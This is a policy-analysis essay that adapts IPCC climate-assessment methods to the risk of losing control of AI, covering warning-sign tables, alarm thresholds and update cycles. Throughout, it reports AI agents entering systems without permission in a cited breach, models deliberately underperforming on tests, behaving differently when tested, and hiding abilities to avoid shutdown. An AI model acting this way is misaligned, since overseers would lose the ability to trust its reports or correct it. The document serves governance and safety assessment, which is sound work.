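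Recovery is the least understood aspect of an AI catastrophe. Yoshua Bengio, in the press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, names three conditions that came together in the Hugging Face incident: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The immediate consequences were limited, so these conditions are not enough for a catastrophe. The agents would also have had to be impossible to stop. No incident or experiment has produced such a system. People who think one could exist argue that it might copy itself beyond its developer's reach, or become so embedded in essential services that nobody would dare switch it off. Because there is so little evidence or agreement, any finding about recovery has low confidence. The IPCC's guidance would still allow such a finding in an assessment, because the subject is an area of major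 concern.

### Weak limits on an AI storyline

Physics and past climates limit AR6's storylines, but no comparable law connects how developers train an AI system to the aims it acquires, and there is no earlier loss of control to compare with. A writer can therefore give the AI whatever abilities the storyline requires.

AI systems need electricity and working chips, so anyone who describes an AI killing everyone within a month has to explain who would then run the power stations. The story also has to be consistent. For example, an AI that can hide its plans from every expert for years would not need to strike early to avoid being caught. These checks rule out careless stories but leave many that nobody can test.

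Chin uses pathway models to describe how AI could cause a catastrophe. Each model divides a risk into a hazard, an event and a consequence, and maps the steps between them in a flowchart. For biological weapons, the hazard is an AI model with dangerous knowledge, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin also compares each risk with a historical precedent and discusses where the two differ. With a flowchart, a critic can challenge a particular step instead of the whole story, and a government can look for a safeguard at that step. But anyone can draw a flowchart for a false story, so having one doesn't show that the steps are realistic.

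Each step in a storyline needs its own evidence. WCRP and IPCC recommend combining several independent lines of evidence on tipping points, and using models that range from very simple to very detailed. AI research has a rough equivalent in toy experiments (such as the one with the coin-collecting agent), laboratory tests of commercial models, and real incidents. All three support the claim that training can produce unintended aims, which is a good reason to give that claim high confidence. None of them has tested whether people could recover from a serious escape by a much more capable system.

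Climate storylines have gaps too. Participants at the 2025 workshop noted that current Earth system models leave out the interaction between ice sheets and ocean circulation, and that no past period exactly matches the present, because the climate has never been pushed so fast. They still found storylines helpful where the likelihood is unknown. But a climate scientist who doubts a storyline can often test it by running a model. For AI, Uuk and colleagues warn that even good tests may not carry over to future systems with different designs, and that testing one property at a time misses what several could do together. Because an AI storyline is harder to check, an assessment should keep it much shorter than AR6's.

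### If control were lost

Researchers can shut down the AMOC in a climate model to study the consequences, but no model lets them do the same with human control of AI. The firmest part of the conditional statement, that people could not reliably correct later harm, therefore follows only from the definition of a lasting loss of control.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) suggests that AI systems could control critical infrastructure and divert essential resources, with results as severe as humanity's lasting disempowerment or extinction. Its case studies cover smaller failures, in which AI was one component of a control system. They may help identify what makes a larger failure more likely, but they cannot show which of the worst outcomes would follow. The specimen entry therefore lists these harms only as things that "could" occur, with low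 confidence, whereas AR6 could describe the effects of an AMOC collapse as "very likely".

Assessors can make firmer statements about less extreme cases. *The Loss of Control Playbook* grades loss of control by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to end. A "deviation" is mild and easy to end, a "bounded" loss is severe but people can end it, and a "strict" loss is severe and lasting. The Hugging Face breach seems closest to a deviation. Booth notes that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have had much worse consequences.

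Ending an AI catastrophe might mean switching off AI systems that essential services rely on, so planners could study a limited loss of those systems now. A hospital could run a drill without its AI and might find that it can treat emergencies for two days but cannot process test results. Like AR6's finding on the AMOC, this would be conditional, describing what happens if the loss occurs. It would also matter for recovery, because people are more likely to hesitate over a shutdown if they don't know what else will stop working.

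### No single scale for the danger

AR6's statement about direction works because global warming is a single quantity, measured in degrees. In AI, at least three quantities share that role: capability (what a system can do), autonomy (how much it does without a person's approval), and deployment (how many copies are running and what they can reach).

Combining the three into one number requires a theory of how they interact. Suppose experts score two systems from 1 to 10 on each.

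| System | Capability | Autonomy | Deployment | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research model in a laboratory | 9 | 3 | 1 | 13 | 27 |
| Widely used office agent | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 64 |

The laboratory model looks slightly more dangerous if the experts add the scores, but the office agent looks more than twice as dangerous if they multiply them. No evidence shows which method is right. To compare two systems without choosing a method, the experts need one system to score at least as high as the other on all three scores. If the scores were unrelated and there were no ties, each system would have a 1 in 8 chance of being higher on all three, so experts could rank only a quarter of all pairs.

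Deployment is especially hard to score. OpenAI reports that a research model it used only internally was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, the most severe activity of its kind that it has found from its models. A scale based on the number of customers would have rated that model almost harmless. Internal use can also be extensive. According to ai-monitor, about 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform.

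Developers' own scales would not fill the gap. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, examined the first version of Anthropic's safety policy, which assigned AI models to numbered safety levels. Such levels rank models by risk without showing how far apart they are. They also rate each model separately, although several models that are each below the threshold for catastrophe might exceed it together. ai-monitor also reports that OpenAI rated its GPT-6.2 Astra model "High" for AI self-improvement. A government can likewise learn from this rating that the model has passed a threshold, but not how much the danger has grown.

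Assessors can still state the direction of change, because the three quantities are rising together, as the level and speed of warming do in AR6's scenarios. *The Loss of Control Playbook* predicts that capabilities will keep growing while companies and governments gain stronger reasons to use AI in high-stakes work.

The specimen entry adds "with safeguards unchanged" because safeguards can improve too. Developers commonly use one advanced AI agent to monitor another, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains, so greater capability can help the people monitoring a system as well as the system itself. The United Nations panel finds that safeguards are not advancing as fast as capabilities. The entry has medium confidence because researchers broadly agree that the probability rises, but their evidence comes from small failures. As with AR6's statement on warming,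 nobody can say how much it rises.

### Warning signs and who could measure them

Glaciologists can watch Thwaites Glacier for warning signs. For AI, useful warning signs would be events or quantities that people could recognise without first agreeing on the AI's motive. Experts still disagree about whether the Hugging Face agents were "rogue", for example, but nobody disputes that they entered systems without permission.

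| Warning sign | Who could measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| More unauthorised actions that reach outside systems, per million hours of use | Developers, with checks by a regulator | Somebody has to notice them |
| Longer delays before people detect and stop such actions | Developers and the organisations affected | Few cases so far |
| A larger share of AI research led by AI | Developers, using a common definition | Companies count it differently |
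| Worse results on standard tests of oversight | Government institutes such as AISI | Systems may behave differently in tests |
| Essential services that can run for less time without AI | Their operators and regulators | Shows the difficulty of recovery, not the chance of an escape |

Delays in detection are already somewhat concerning. The unauthorised activity at OpenAI began in May. Hugging Face announced an attack on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed five days later that its models had carried it out.

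Without a common definition, Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures on AI-led research cannot be compared or added together. Anthropic reports the share of its research that AI leads. According to ai-monitor, OpenAI reports that each of its researchers directs almost six eight-hour days of agents' work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. Both figures have risen steeply.

Reporting rules are also unsettled. In a September 2026 letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, asked the British AI minister what reporting requirements covered incidents like the Hugging Face breach and whether they were adequate.

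A single sign can easily be a false alarm. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) argues that earlier studies did not establish which combination of behaviours would show that a system was approaching loss of control. It proposes judging 13 aspects of a system's behaviour together, grouped under three factors. Requiring several signs together reduces false alarms but makes it easier to miss a real danger. The next table assumes three unrelated signs, each appearing in 20% of safe years and before 70% of real losses of control.

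| Rule for raising the alarm | False alarm in a safe year | Alarm before a real loss |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sign | 49% | 97% |
| Any two signs | 10% | 78% |
| All three signs | 1% | 34% |

The right rule depends on what the alarm would trigger. If it only brought in extra inspectors, a government could accept a false alarm every other year. If it stopped the training of new models, the government would probably want at least two warning signs, and would have to accept a greater chance of acting too late.

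### Whether the signs would come in time

London has set deadlines for its flood defences decades ahead, but there would be much less time to prepare for dangerous AI. Suppose agents become dangerous once they can complete tasks eight times as long as today's, which is three doublings away. The United Nations panel cites a doubling time of four to seven months, so agents would reach that point in 12 to 21 months. A law that took 18 months to pass would be six months late at the faster rate and three months early at the slower one.

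An alarm might leave little time to act. By Anthropic's figures, the share of its research led by AI rose from 1% in February to 26% in November. If it had grown exponentially, an alarm set at 10% would have gone off less than three months before the share reached 26%. Growth was probably uneven, but that whole interval could have fallen between two meetings of a committee that met twice a year.

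Governments would therefore have to choose their responses before the warning signs appear. For example, a regulator could require developers to keep a tested method of shutting down their agents and to use it automatically when unauthorised actions pass a set rate. This would save the time otherwise spent on debate. It would not help with a system that showed no signs until people could no longer stop it. This is possible in principle, because such a system would have a reason to hide its abilities, and no list of warning signs can rule it out.

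### Reactions to what is published or measured

An AI company might change its behaviour in response to a published threshold, whereas an ice sheet will not respond to one published by the IPCC. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control as a risk that developers must assess, which gives developers a reason to do well on whatever tests regulators accept, even if the real danger stays the same. Uuk and colleagues cite research showing that results on many safety tests closely follow general capability, so a company could present a more capable model as a safer one.

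AI systems can also distort the results. A published test may have been in a model's training data, or the model may deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Both studies of deliberate underperformance that Uuk and colleagues reviewed had serious flaws, so it is unclear how often models do this.

Testers can respond by keeping some tests private and replacing them often. They can also rely more on incidents in ordinary use, which are harder to prepare for. Relying on incidents would give companies a reason not to look for them, so regulators should collect reports from affected organisations as well as from developers. In the Hugging Face case, the victim disclosed the incident before the developer did.

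Publishing a detailed account of how an AI system might escape could help someone who wanted to build one that would escape. The account might also end up in the data that developers use to train later systems, though any influence on those systems' behaviour is speculative. The specimen entry takes an easy precaution by naming the conditions for a catastrophe and leaving out the methods, which most planners don't need.

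Some warnings are published to prompt action. The British government published AISI's letter on 30 November. On the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the prime minister warned that AI could advance faster than human control and asked for a G-20 agreement in 2027. If such an agreement prevented a disaster, critics might later say that the warning had been wrong. The phrase "with safeguards unchanged" guards against this criticism by making the warning conditional, as emissions scenarios do for the IPCC's projections.

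### Updating the assessment fast enough

If the length of task that AI agents can complete kept doubling at the rate the United Nations panel cites, it would double 10 to 18 times in a six-year IPCC cycle, growing at least a thousandfold between assessments. The trend may not last that long, but even a single paper can go out of date. Uuk and colleagues searched for studies until August 2025 and published their review in October 2026. They found that the evidence leans against AI systems understanding their own situation, which already fits poorly with signs that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests.

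The obvious response is to publish shorter documents more often. The United Nations says its panel will issue regular assessments and thematic briefs. The panel published its brief on the Hugging Face breach on 21 September, two months after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach. This was an unedited advance version, and the panel planned to post updates on the same page, with earlier versions listed below.

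Faster assessment gives reviewers less time to find mistakes. Frequent revisions could also cause the "whiplash effect" that troubles coastal planners. An assessment could limit both problems by separating the parts that change slowly from those that change quickly. The definition of lasting loss of control, the four conditions and the rules for rating evidence could go through a full review every few years. The evidence and the ratings could be open to revision every few months and after any serious incident.

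Quick revisions would be easier to trust if they followed fixed rules. Uuk and colleagues set out their full scoring rules so that others can rate new studies the same way. A panel with such rules could also decide in advance what would change a rating. For example, if an AI agent held out for a week against a determined attempt to shut it down, the panel could withdraw its medium confidence that current systems are not capable enough, and publish the change and the reasons for it within days.
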